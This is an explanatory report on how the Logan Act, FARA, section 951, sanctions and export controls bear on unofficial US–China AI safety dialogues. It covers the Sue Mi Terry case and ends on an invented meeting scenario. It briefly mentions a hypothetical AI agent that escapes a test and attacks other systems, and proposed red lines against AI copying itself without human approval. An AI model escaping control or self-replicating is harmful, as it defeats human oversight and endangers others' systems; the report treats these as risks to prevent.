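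Section 951 is also narrower than FARA in that it does not cover work for a private foreign organisation and its definition, unlike FARA's, does not mention requests. A scholar who does one favour for a diplomat, and felt free to refuse, has not clearly agreed to the diplomat's direction or control.

Litang Liang, a Boston man accused of reporting to Chinese officials on local activists, argued that this definition of "agent" was too vague. The judge thought it was clear enough, in an opinion that The Volokh Conspiracy excerpts. A jury still acquitted Liang in 2025.

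The lawyer Pickard (2026) writes in *Foreign Agent Crackdown Continues* that someone who registers under FARA does not need to notify the Attorney General separately under section 951.

### Bringing a message home

Both laws concern what an agent does inside the United States, so an AI researcher's conversation in Beijing does not by itself violate either, and the risk begins when the researcher returns.

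She may, on her own initiative, tell a Senate staffer that in her judgement the Chinese ministry is open to reporting AI incidents. But if the ministry official had asked her to give the staffer a proposal, stress two points and report back, she would be acting at a foreign government's request to influence US policy, which is close to the core of what FARA covers. If she had also agreed to keep taking such instructions, she could face a charge under section 951.

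The Logan Act may punish an American participant for taking an American proposal to a Chinese ministry, and the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) may require her to register before she brings a Chinese proposal back. Carrying messages both ways is a large part of what people want from Track 2 dialogues.

Similarly, she can interview the official and publish an article about the meeting that agrees with him. But if he suggests the article, supplies the argument and approves the draft, the article starts to look like his, published under her name.

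Travel money does not make a participant a foreign agent if all she does in return is attend a meeting and speak her mind. It is normal for a Chinese host to pay for the hotel. But money and gifts can help a prosecutor explain why she later agreed to a request, especially if she hid them from her employer.

### The prosecution of Sue Mi Terry

Sue Mi Terry worked as a CIA analyst and on the White House National Security Council before becoming a think-tank expert on Korea. In July 2024 a grand jury charged her with failing to register under FARA and with conspiring to violate it, alleging that she had worked for South Korea for a decade. She was not charged under section 951.

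The Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Sue Mi Terry* (2024), describes many things that an organiser of unofficial dialogues might routinely do. In December 2016 a South Korean diplomat asked Terry to help arrange a meeting with an official of the incoming Trump administration. He then sent her points to "stress" if she met the official at a party, but the official did not attend.

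In January 2019, Terry organised a private roundtable at her think tank for the head of South Korea's intelligence agency, at the request of one of the agency's officers. The officer suggested which former American officials to invite and sent the names to Seoul for approval. A senior Pentagon official attended, as did a former senior American intelligence official, who later told the FBI he could not think of another time a think tank had invited him to meet the serving head of a foreign intelligence service.

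In March 2023 a diplomat phoned Terry about relations between South Korea and Japan. She sent him questions she needed answered to write an op-ed. He answered the next day, and a major American newspaper published her article later that day. The following month another diplomat offered her $500 for an article about a presidential summit. She asked what angle he would like, and he answered that the summit was "good for Korea and the alliance".

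Other allegations are much further from ordinary think-tank work. In June 2022 Terry attended an off-the-record meeting on North Korea with the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken. An intelligence officer picked her up immediately afterwards in an embassy car and photographed her notes. Intelligence officers also bought her two designer handbags and a coat. They put about $37,000 into an account she controlled at her think tank, using embassy cheques that hid its source.

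Prosecutors also had unusually good evidence that Terry knew about the law. FBI agents had warned her in 2014 that South Korean intelligence might offer to pay secretly for conferences. She testified to Congress three times, and each time signed a form stating that she was not registered under FARA.

Terry said she was innocent. Her lawyer said she had been a harsh critic of the South Korean government and that prosecutors were treating an independent scholar's work as a crime. Terry also argued that they had unfairly singled her out over a close American ally. In January 2026 she asked the judge to dismiss the charges as defective and unconstitutional, according to *Ex-CIA Analyst Says FARA Case Is Flawed, Unconstitutional* (Bishop, 2026).

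Civil liberties groups supported her. A brief described in the Knight Institute's *United States v. Terry* warned that FARA's terms could cover many kinds of journalists and non-profits with foreign connections. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *United States v. Terry* (2025) objected that much of the alleged conduct resembled reporting, in which a journalist sends an official questions and then publishes. This is a good objection to using the article about Japan as evidence, but it does not explain the handbags. It is also less convincing for the article about the summit, because few reporters ask an official to choose their angle and then take his money.

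In February 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the indictment. He rejected the argument that enforcing FARA through criminal charges chills protected speech (Setty, 2026, *NY Judge Rejects 1st Amendment Challenge In FARA Case*). The trial was due to begin on 27 October (Korea Pro, 2026, *Sue Mi Terry deal limits scrutiny of South Korean intelligence in Washington*).

Two weeks before that date, the Justice Department agreed to suspend the prosecution for a year and then drop it if Terry complies with conditions. The Korea Times' *US to drop S. Korea intelligence case against ex-CIA analyst* (2026) reports that these restrict her travel and her contacts with the South Korean government, and Kang's *Sue Terry* (2026) reports that they ban contact with South Korea's intelligence service. Prosecutors said only that the deal served her interests and those of the United States.

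Terry did not admit wrongdoing, but she acknowledged sharing her notes from the Blinken meeting and receiving handbags and coats worth about $9,245 from South Korean intelligence, as ABC News' *US halts prosecution of former CIA analyst* (2026) reported. She also acknowledged 19 meals at fine restaurants and the money for her programme.

Because of the deal, no jury decided how much of this was illegal. Other think tanks would have learned far more about their own risk if prosecutors had charged only the roundtable and the op-eds. Still, Terry spent more than two years under indictment, and her employer, the Council on Foreign Relations, put her on unpaid leave.

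### The China cases of 2026

Prosecutors have had more success with section 951 cases involving China. In May 2026 they charged Eileen Wang, the mayor of Arcadia, California, and she agreed to plead guilty. According to the Justice Department's *Arcadia, California, Mayor Federally Charged with Acting as Illegal Agent*, Wang had helped run a news website for Chinese Americans before and around the time she joined the city council.

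In June 2021 a Chinese official sent Wang and others an article denying that there was genocide or forced labour in Xinjiang. She posted it within minutes and sent back the link. Later she edited another article at the official's request, reported how many people had viewed it, and replied to his praise with "Thank you leader." Americans are free to publish such articles, but Wang committed a crime by doing so under Chinese officials' direction without notifying the Attorney General. Yaoning Sun, who ran the website with her, is serving four years in prison.

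Also in May, a New York jury convicted Lu Jianwang, an American citizen, of acting as an illegal Chinese agent and obstructing justice, but acquitted him of conspiracy. Lu had helped open an unofficial station for China's Ministry of Public Security in Manhattan. His lawyers described the station as a community centre where people played ping-pong and renewed Chinese driving licences, but prosecutors showed that officials had also asked him to help locate a dissident.

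Neither case looks much like a Track 2 dialogue. But Wang's case shows that an article can be part of a section 951 offence, and that an official's requests and the replies may still be on someone's phone five years later.

### What the Justice Department says it will charge

On her first day as attorney general, in February 2025, Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under FARA and section 951 only for conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". Otherwise, they were to focus on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance. She also disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had supplied many of the cases.

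In July 2025 prosecutors cited the policy when they moved to drop foreign-agent charges against Representative Henry Cuellar, whom they had accused of taking bribes to help Azerbaijan. But prosecutors continued to pursue Terry, and told the judge that FARA applies to work for allies as well as adversaries. Mayer Brown thinks the factors that matter in practice are whether someone worked for a foreign government and whether a current or former official acted in secret.

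However, a presidential memorandum of September 2025 told investigators to consider FARA charges when they suspect organisations, including non-profits, or Americans with close foreign ties of supporting domestic terrorism. That description should not fit an AI dialogue, but Mayer Brown advises think tanks and universities with foreign funding to bear the memorandum in mind, because it gives investigators a reason to look into foreign ties.

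Bondi has since left, and Todd Blanche is now attorney general, according to CBS News' *AG Blanche, other high-level DOJ appointees can take part in political campaigns*. In September 2026 the Justice Department issued a press release reminding the public that failing to register as a foreign agent can bring criminal and civil penalties. Criminal enforcement had been relatively quiet since the previous year, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026). Aaron and Hickey (2026) treat the announcement as unusual in the Just Security podcast *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* In October 2026 the department suspended its best-known FARA case.

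These signals are hard to reconcile. A dialogue participant should not rely on the 2025 policy, because it did not limit civil enforcement and an attorney general can change it without Congress.

### When a conversation is an export

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, cover information as well as goods. They define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or, in some cases, use a particular item. Sharing such information with a foreigner in writing, aloud or by letting them look at a screen counts as releasing it.

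If the AI researcher explains controlled technology in Beijing, she has exported it to China. If she explains it to a Chinese citizen in Washington, the rules generally treat this as an export to China too, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The rules still apply if they meet in Geneva or by video. The rules treat permanent residents of the United States like citizens, so a Chinese professor with a green card can usually hear what an American can.

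Whether an export needs a licence depends on what the technology is for, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Most information exchanged at a policy meeting isn't on the Commerce Department's control list, but sharing even unlisted technology with a guest from an organisation on the Entity List may require a licence. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. As with sanctions, the government can impose a civil penalty for an honest mistake.

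### Published information and fundamental research

The export regulations do not cover published information. Information counts as published once anyone may obtain it and pass it on, for example from a public website, a library or an open conference. An American can therefore explain a published paper to a Chinese official line by line. She may also send an unpublished manuscript to a foreign co-author if they intend to make it public.

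Information shared at a closed meeting under the Chatham House Rule does not count as published, because the public could not attend. A speaker with technical slides can avoid much of the export-control problem by posting them online first, if her employer agrees and the slides contain nothing classified.

The other important exclusion is for fundamental research, meaning scientific work whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely. It covers information that arises during the research, so a university team can discuss its methods with a Chinese visitor before the paper is published. The team must intend to publish the information and must not have agreed to keep it secret for commercial or national security reasons. If managers at an AI company decide what a researcher may publish, she has a weaker claim to the exclusion until they approve publication.

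These exclusions have limits. A separate rule forbids Americans to support certain weapons programmes or Chinese military-intelligence bodies, and it can apply even when the information needs no licence. The State Department has stricter rules for military technology.

### Chips, models and weights

The strictest AI-related controls concern chips. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to send China advanced AI chips, much of the equipment for making them, and the technology needed to develop or produce either. An engineer who explains an unpublished chip design to someone in Shanghai may need a licence. The Commerce Department left deemed exports out of some of these requirements, so the same explanation to a Chinese citizen in California might not need one. An engineer would be wise to check with a lawyer before relying on that exception.

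The export rules for AI models are less settled. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put the unpublished weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, on the export control list. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

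That did not end export controls on models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to force the American company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic does not let customers download its weights, so the department apparently restricted access to the models as well as copies of them.

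The department can also require a licence by writing to a company privately. A participant from an AI company therefore cannot be sure from the public rules alone that she may demonstrate a new model to Chinese guests, and should ask her employer's export lawyers.

### What can an AI safety researcher share?

Most discussion of AI safety needs no licence, because it is published or too general to help anyone build a controlled item. The harder cases involve safety work that depends on details of chips, weapons or hacking.

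| Subject | Usually safe to share | May need a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | A published test and its published results | Unpublished details that reveal how a company built a closed model |
| Incident reports | What went wrong in general terms, and whom to call | Source code or weights attached to explain the fault |
| Verifying an agreement | The idea that chips could report where they are | An unpublished design for building this into an advanced chip |
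| Biological risk | Whether a model refuses dangerous requests | Unpublished steps for producing a controlled pathogen |
| Cyber risk | A flaw reported so that its owner can fix it | Instructions for developing software that breaks into computers |

The export regulations control technology for developing "intrusion software", but exempt exchanges for disclosing vulnerabilities or responding to cyber incidents. This exemption would help American and Chinese experts who wanted to warn each other about an AI agent that had escaped from a test and was attacking other systems. There is no similar general exception for AI safety, so a good purpose would not excuse the engineer who brought the chip design.

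The AI researcher can explain her test to people in Beijing without breaching export controls if she keeps to what she has published. She would run into difficulty if someone then asked why the test fails on a particular company's model, and the honest answer depended on something the company has never made public.

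## How do the US–China AI dialogues deal with the two governments?

Americans and Chinese have held unofficial talks about AI since at least 2019. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026 that Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, had counted 12 such dialogues between China and the West. He gave no date for the count, and some of the 12 may not involve Americans.

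### Four dialogues

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held talks on AI and national security for seven years. John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the early talks. Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, two American participants who used to work in the US government, discuss the talks in *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings podcast. Edelman says both sides fear that AI could lead them into a war neither wants, or help terrorists make biological weapons. Hass describes progress as "very jagged", with some meetings that seem to achieve nothing.

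The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, arranged two meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023, which the Financial Times revealed in January 2024. Staff from the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met experts from Tsinghua University and other state-backed Chinese institutions to discuss the risks of AI and possible technical cooperation. Cohere is Canadian, so the Logan Act may not have applied to some of its staff, unless they were helping an American break it.

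The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. The first took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house, and later ones were held in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants in this series issue public statements. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September they asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies.

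The fourth dialogue, on military AI, met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the two governments' first official talks on AI. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* is based on interviews with Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and an unnamed former senior US official. The article does not identify the convener.

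The Thailand group took up AI in about 2018. It worked on a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons and on shared definitions, because the two sides had been misunderstanding each other. Where the Americans said "system", the Chinese might use a word that translated as "platform". In one exercise, a weapon from the imaginary country of Green-Land killed a pilot from Blue-Land, and Green-Land had to explain that the algorithm was to blame. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe this in a real crisis. They moved on to standards for testing such weapons and investigating accidents, which the Americans hoped to finalise in Thailand.

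Much of what outsiders believe about these talks goes further than what the people involved have said.

| Dialogue | On the record | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua | Hass and Edelman describe its subjects and say that governments can disown its ideas | That either government adopted a particular idea because of it |
| Geneva, 2023 | The Shaikh Group acknowledged arranging the meetings | That officials who knew about them also approved of them |
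| International Dialogues on AI Safety | The scientists publish signed statements | That the statements changed a government's policy |
| Thailand, 2024 | Shanahan describes the work under his own name; his colleague describes it anonymously | That AI reached the presidents' agenda in 2023 because of Track 2 talks |

### How officials give their blessing

Before the Thailand meeting, the American team discussed its plans with Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging-technology offices, and it was due to review the results with them afterwards. A participant told DefenseScoop that former officials also talk informally to old colleagues and "basically debrief over a beer". The participant hoped that the Chinese participants were doing something similar in Beijing.

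Meeting Pentagon officials before the trip gives much better legal protection than debriefing them afterwards, which is too late to authorise anything. The earlier meeting would help to show that US officials knew the purpose of the trip and did not object. However, the Pentagon does not run American diplomacy, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has never said whether a Pentagon official could give permission for talks like these.

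Hoping that Chinese participants will report back to their government also creates a slight problem under the Logan Act. The former senior official assumed that every meeting included someone whose job was to gather information for China, and didn't mind. "We actually want to impart information," the official said, adding that it would travel faster in an intelligence report. The Act covers indirect communication with a foreign government, and after a remark like this it would be hard to argue that the conversation wasn't meant to reach the Chinese government. The official would have a stronger argument about purpose, because explaining how to test a weapon is not an attempt to change China's position in a dispute.

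According to the Financial Times, the White House knew about the Geneva meetings in 2023, as did British and Chinese officials. Their knowledge might be enough for Hemel and Posner, but none of OLC's precedents rests on knowledge alone.

Former officials are useful in these dialogues because they know whom to call in Washington and because people in Beijing are more likely to take their views seriously. Their standing is also a legal risk, because a prosecutor can cite it as evidence of intent.

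Serving officials sometimes attend too. The former senior official recalled a discussion of acceptable error rates in which "a Chinese official" suggested a 75% safety level. When the Americans asked about the other 25%, he replied, perhaps as a joke, "One dead American?" If he was still in office, the session was closer to Track 1.5 than Track 2, and a prosecutor could easily show contact with an officer of a foreign government.

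It is harder to learn who funds the dialogues, since Shanahan, Hass and Edelman did not discuss this in these interviews. A State Department grant would be good evidence of official approval, because officials have to read a proposal before they fund it.

Approval from an American state would not satisfy the Logan Act, which requires the authority of the United States. In October 2026 Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, gave an interview about cooperation to Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly, "What will the US–China AI dialogue in November discuss?") reports his view that Washington may move slowly and that California could go first, building trust and rules that others could later adopt. McNerney was free to say this in an interview, but a Californian delegation that wanted to negotiate with Beijing would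 still need permission from the federal executive.

Kimmel wants both governments to work more closely with participants in these dialogues. He suggests that Washington invite public comments on what the official AI talks should cover, as it did for a new US–China trade board. An American who responded would be writing to her own government, and the Logan Act does not restrict that. If officials then asked her to try out an idea on her Chinese colleagues, she would have much clearer permission than most Track 2 participants get.

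Kimmel also found a reason for officials to be wary. He asked seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial AI talks, to rate 12 possible topics for an official dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The participants in unofficial talks were more hopeful about almost every topic. This is weak evidence, because Kimmel surveyed only 13 people, found through his contacts and their referrals. But if the difference is real, Americans in unofficial talks may be giving their Chinese colleagues an exaggerated idea of what Washington would accept, which is the kind of confusion the Logan Act's defenders worry about.

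### Did human control of nuclear weapons start as a Track 2 idea?

In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had formally agreed on the point. Unofficial groups had been discussing AI and nuclear command before then, but that alone does not show that they influenced the agreement.

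The best testimony for the dialogues' influence comes from an anonymous participant in the Thailand talks, who told DefenseScoop that without Track 2 dialogues, AI probably would not have been among the seven things Biden and Xi agreed on in San Francisco in November 2023. The participant said the subject was so complicated that officials on both sides had to become comfortable with it before they would recommend it to their leaders. This is plausible, but the participant had an obvious interest in saying it. It also explains only why the governments agreed to talk about AI, not why they made a statement about nuclear weapons a year later.

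The nuclear statement has other possible origins. The United States had already adopted the policy for itself in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. In May 2024, a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the official talks held that month. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that each government already thought the restraint was a good idea for its own reasons, and that the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce it.

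If MacCarthy and Schonander are right, unofficial talks could at most have helped each government believe that the other was serious, which would have been worthwhile. These accounts contain no dated memo or named official to show that this happened. Unofficial talks may have helped to put AI on the presidents' agenda, but their part in the nuclear statement is unproven.

The same caution applies to the channel for reporting AI incidents that the governments agreed to set up in September 2026. Xiao Qian, a deputy director of the Tsinghua centre and a leading participant in the dialogue with Brookings, had called for communication mechanisms of this kind in May. But the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow is an obvious precedent, so the governments could have come up with the idea on their own.

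A participant who found proof that a dialogue had influenced a government might hesitate to publish it. A memo showing that an American had persuaded the Chinese foreign ministry to change its position would help show that the dialogue worked, but it would also be good evidence for a Logan Act prosecutor.

### Deniability in Washington and Beijing

Edelman says that Track 2 dialogues let people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability" about the results. Officials may adopt part of an idea or drop it. He insists on distinguishing people like himself from the government.

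Organisers protect that distinction in several ways. Participants speak in a personal capacity, and outsiders usually do not learn who said what. The documents, such as the voluntary code for autonomous weapons, are not binding. Shanahan and his colleague asked DefenseScoop not to publish until the Thailand meeting was over, to "protect the process".

The US government can distance itself from its participants more convincingly than the Chinese government can. If Hass suggests a compromise in Beijing, the White House can say that he works for a private think tank. The Chinese foreign ministry can say that a Tsinghua professor speaks only for herself, but Tsinghua is a state university, and American listeners will wonder whether somebody approved her remarks. AI Safety in China says that the views of such experts do not reflect official policy, though they help to shape the debate in China.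 That influence is much of what makes these views valuable to an American participant, because they may offer an early hint of what Beijing would accept.

A dialogue can in principle be both deniable and authorised, as the talks to free the Bay of Pigs prisoners roughly were. The government can permit a citizen to talk to foreigners without letting her speak for the United States, so a participant can say she has no official role and still claim to have the government's permission.

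But the lack of paperwork that keeps talks deniable also makes it harder to prove that the government permitted them. If the Pentagon officials who met Shanahan's team were asked about the meeting years later, they might say that they had only listened. If Washington had told Beijing that the Americans in Thailand did not speak for the US government, a prosecutor could quote that too. And if nobody kept a record of who said what, a participant accused of making an improper offer would have to rely on the memories of other people, some of whom are in Beijing.

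The disclaimers help a defendant more on the question of intent, because someone who tells everybody that she cannot make promises looks less like a person trying to take over a negotiation. For a well-run dialogue, this probably matters more than the lack of written permission. The exception is when a participant has urged the Chinese government to accept or reject something specific, because she may then badly need a written record of that permission.

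Participants seem reluctant to discuss any of this in public. Hass and Edelman do not mention the Logan Act in their podcast. Shanahan and his colleague do not mention it in the remarks DefenseScoop published either, although both acknowledge being criticised for taking part. Their lawyers may still have advised them about the Act, and other organisers may have raised it elsewhere.

### The Chinese participants

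The Chinese institutions that work on these questions vary in how closely they are tied to the government. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences reports directly to the State Council, China's cabinet. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, is widely believed to belong to the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency. Tsinghua and Fudan are universities, though Tsinghua's centre owes much of its standing to Fu Ying's career as a diplomat.

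An American who gives a proposal to a researcher at the intelligence ministry's think tank should assume that the ministry will read it. Under the Logan Act, that researcher is much more likely than a Fudan professor to count as a foreign government's agent. The American should also be more careful about agreeing to do the researcher favours, because even an innocent-sounding one could be for Chinese intelligence.

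Some requests are obviously sensitive. In 2026 a Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found previously unknown flaws in software. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

Staff at Chinese state universities and institutes normally need their employer's approval to travel abroad for work, and many have to leave their passports with the employer between trips. International conferences held in China also need approval, sometimes from a ministry or a provincial government. An American participant can therefore infer that someone in the system allowed her Chinese colleagues to attend, but not that they have instructions or that whoever gave the approval cared what they would say.

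Chinese AI specialists may face closer control. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. They may find it easier to attend a meeting in Geneva or Thailand than one in Washington.

Chinese participants also risk much heavier punishment than the Logan Act's maximum of three years in prison. Under China's criminal code, a person who illegally gives state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation can go to prison for life in the most serious cases. Since July 2023, China's Counter-Espionage Law has covered documents and data relating to "national security and interests", even if they are not classified as secret. The law does not define those interests.

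China's revised State Secrets Law, which took effect in May 2024, requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", meaning internal information that is not classified but could do harm if leaked. People whose jobs give them access to state secrets need permission to leave the country, and the restriction can continue for some time after they change jobs.

These laws make some ordinary Track 2 questions dangerous to answer. Suppose an American in Beijing asks a Tsinghua scholar who has advised the foreign ministry how it plans to respond to the next American proposal. The scholar may know, and the answer may be a work secret or something more serious. Collecting such answers could also put the American at risk, because she is subject to Chinese law while she is there. Asking what the scholar himself thinks is safer for both of them.

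China is also tightening its controls on technology exports. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. The draft would exempt technology already made public through papers or open-source releases. A Chinese engineer could therefore explain a published model to an American visitor but might need a licence to explain unpublished details of how her company trained it. US export rules restrict Americans in a very similar way.

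### Official talks, 2024 to 2026

The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American team. The foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese team, with support from the technology ministries. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected strongly to American controls on AI chips. According to Geopolitechs, the meeting produced no joint statement and no specific project.

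Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation, which left the two sides with different ideas of the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between the delegations, since the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. The governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

President Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, and on 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed they had agreed to start a dialogue. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists. After a first session that September, the presidents agreed at their Washington summit to continue the dialogue and set up the channel for AI incidents.

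The White House calls the US–China AI dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. It was not clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The governments left those questions for November. A person connected with the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian that there had been too little time for specifics in September. According to the account, the next session was expected to cover how to classify AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what should happen if a side failed to do so. On 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent gave a shorter list of what the two sides would do through the dialogue: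 share testing methods and create a direct way to warn of serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

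It is unclear whether the AI dialogue itself met in November. On November 24, the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) (roughly, "What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?") still described the session as planned for that month. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### When does AI become a "dispute"?

Official talks are good news for people who have long called for them, but the talks also bring more AI topics within OLC's definition of a dispute.

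Chip controls met that definition by May 2024 at the latest, when the Chinese delegation protested about them in Geneva. The reporting of AI incidents probably meets it now, because the governments have agreed to have a channel but haven't settled how it will work. Testing methods are a closer case, because Bessent says the governments will share them, which doesn't mean they disagree about them. Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua scholar, would like the two countries to discuss AI's effects on employment. An American could talk to him about that with little legal risk under the Act, unless the governments start negotiating over it.

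A dialogue can therefore become riskier even if nothing about it changes. If an American at a closed meeting in 2025 had urged a Chinese official to accept a 24-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents, she would have had a good argument that there was no dispute, because the governments were not discussing AI risks that year. If she repeated the advice in December 2026, she would be doing the same thing as the AI researcher in Beijing who argued for the American proposal, and OLC's reading makes that a crime.

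Brookings says that its dialogue with Tsinghua has explored new issues before the governments had fully worked out their positions. Under OLC's reading of the Logan Act, that is also the legally safest time for such talks. But the participants' ideas are most useful to officials when a negotiation is about to begin or has stalled, and by then the two governments may well be in a dispute over the subject.

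A defendant could reply that the official dialogue is not a negotiation. MacCarthy and Schonander think it should not be one. They want technical experts to compare ways of testing models and reducing risks without trading concessions, and they would keep export controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. If the governments followed this advice, it would be hard to say what they were disputing. Hemel and Posner would presumably agree, since they think a dispute needs something like a clash of claims.

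The official talks have not developed quite like that, however. The Global Times described the first session as part of the same consultations that covered tariffs, which makes it look more like bargaining than a scientific exchange. Governments bargain over deadlines for reporting incidents and penalties for missing them. Chinese experts also expect disagreement. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May that China would not accept risk-assessment rules "defined unilaterally by the US". A prosecutor could use all of this to show that the two sides' interests compete, which OLC considers enough even when negotiations are friendly.

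A defendant who discussed incident reporting or chip controls would probably lose the argument that no dispute exists, at least before a judge who accepts OLC's reading. She would have a better chance if she had only compared testing methods, and she could still contest her intent or claim that she had permission.

The agreement that Bessent described after Shenzhen is harder to classify. An American at a Track 2 meeting in December might urge a Chinese general to keep a human in charge of every major military strike. If the presidents really agreed on this, she would only be repeating their common policy, but if China agreed to something vaguer, as the Xinhua account suggests, she might be pressing its government on a point that is still open. She would have no way to find out which is true, and a prosecutor could prove that a dispute existed only by contradicting the treasury secretary.

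## How do the laws apply to one AI safety meeting?

This is an invented example. A small non-profit in Washington plans a private two-day meeting in Singapore in March 2027 about reporting serious AI incidents, a subject on which the American and Chinese governments are still negotiating. It invites five people:

- an American professor who studies AI safety
- an employee of an American AI lab, who is an Indian citizen with a US green card
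- a British chair, who runs a research institute in London
- a scholar at a Chinese university, who advises a ministry
- a serving official from that ministry, who will attend in a personal capacity

Nine days before the meeting, the Chinese scholar asks to bring a retired scientist, who turns out to be on an American sanctions list.

Five sets of American rules could apply.

| Law | Who can break it | What triggers liability | Is intent needed? | Maximum penalty | Recent enforcement |
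|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logan Act | US citizens, and anyone who helps one | Unauthorised contact with a foreign government | Yes, to influence it in a dispute with the US or defeat a US measure | 3 years in prison | No indictment since 1852 |
| Sanctions | US persons, and foreigners who cause a violation | Dealing in money, goods or services with a listed person | Only for criminal charges | Civil: $377,700 or twice the transaction; criminal: 20 years and $1 million | OFAC refused a dialogue in 2022 and reversed itself in 2024 |
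| FARA | Anyone acting in the US for a foreign principal | Political or similar work without registering | Yes, for criminal charges | 5 years and $250,000 | Terry prosecution suspended in October 2026 |
| Section 951 | Anyone acting in the US under a foreign government's direction or control | Failing to notify the Attorney General | Must have agreed to the direction or control | 10 years | One conviction and one plea agreement in May 2026 |
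| Export controls | Anyone who shares covered technology | Sharing it without a required licence | Only for criminal charges | 20 years | Anthropic had to withdraw two models in June 2026 |

All five laws can apply to the professor. The lab employee is not a citizen, so he could break the Logan Act only by helping her break it. He is still a US person under sanctions law.

The British chair is not a US person while he is in London or Singapore. But the sanctions regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile penalise anyone who "causes a violation", so he could be liable if he got the non-profit to pay the listed scientist's hotel bill. His institute is also a foreign principal under FARA, so a request from it can raise the same FARA question as one from Beijing.

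### The guest list

The non-profit checks every name against OFAC's lists before it sends an invitation. The search is free, but many Chinese people share a name. If a guest's name matches one on the lists, the non-profit may have to ask for a date of birth, which is awkward when the guest is a serving official.

The non-profit also needs to check employers. The scholar's university is not on the Entity List, but she has a part-time post at a company mostly owned by a listed one. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the list's restrictions to such affiliates, but it later suspended the change. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the suspension now lasts until 10 January 2027. Unless the department extends the suspension again, a check the non-profit made in December will be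 out of date by March.

The non-profit may ask the scholar whom to invite, but it should make the decision itself. In the case against Sue Mi Terry, prosecutors used as evidence a roundtable guest list that went to Seoul for approval. ICNL (2026), a centre for non-profit law, advises organisations not to write that they are working "on behalf of" or at "the request of" a foreigner if they are not. The invitation should therefore not begin "At the request of our partners in Beijing" if they made no such request. If the ministry did make the request, deleting the phrase does not reduce the legal risk.

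### The late addition

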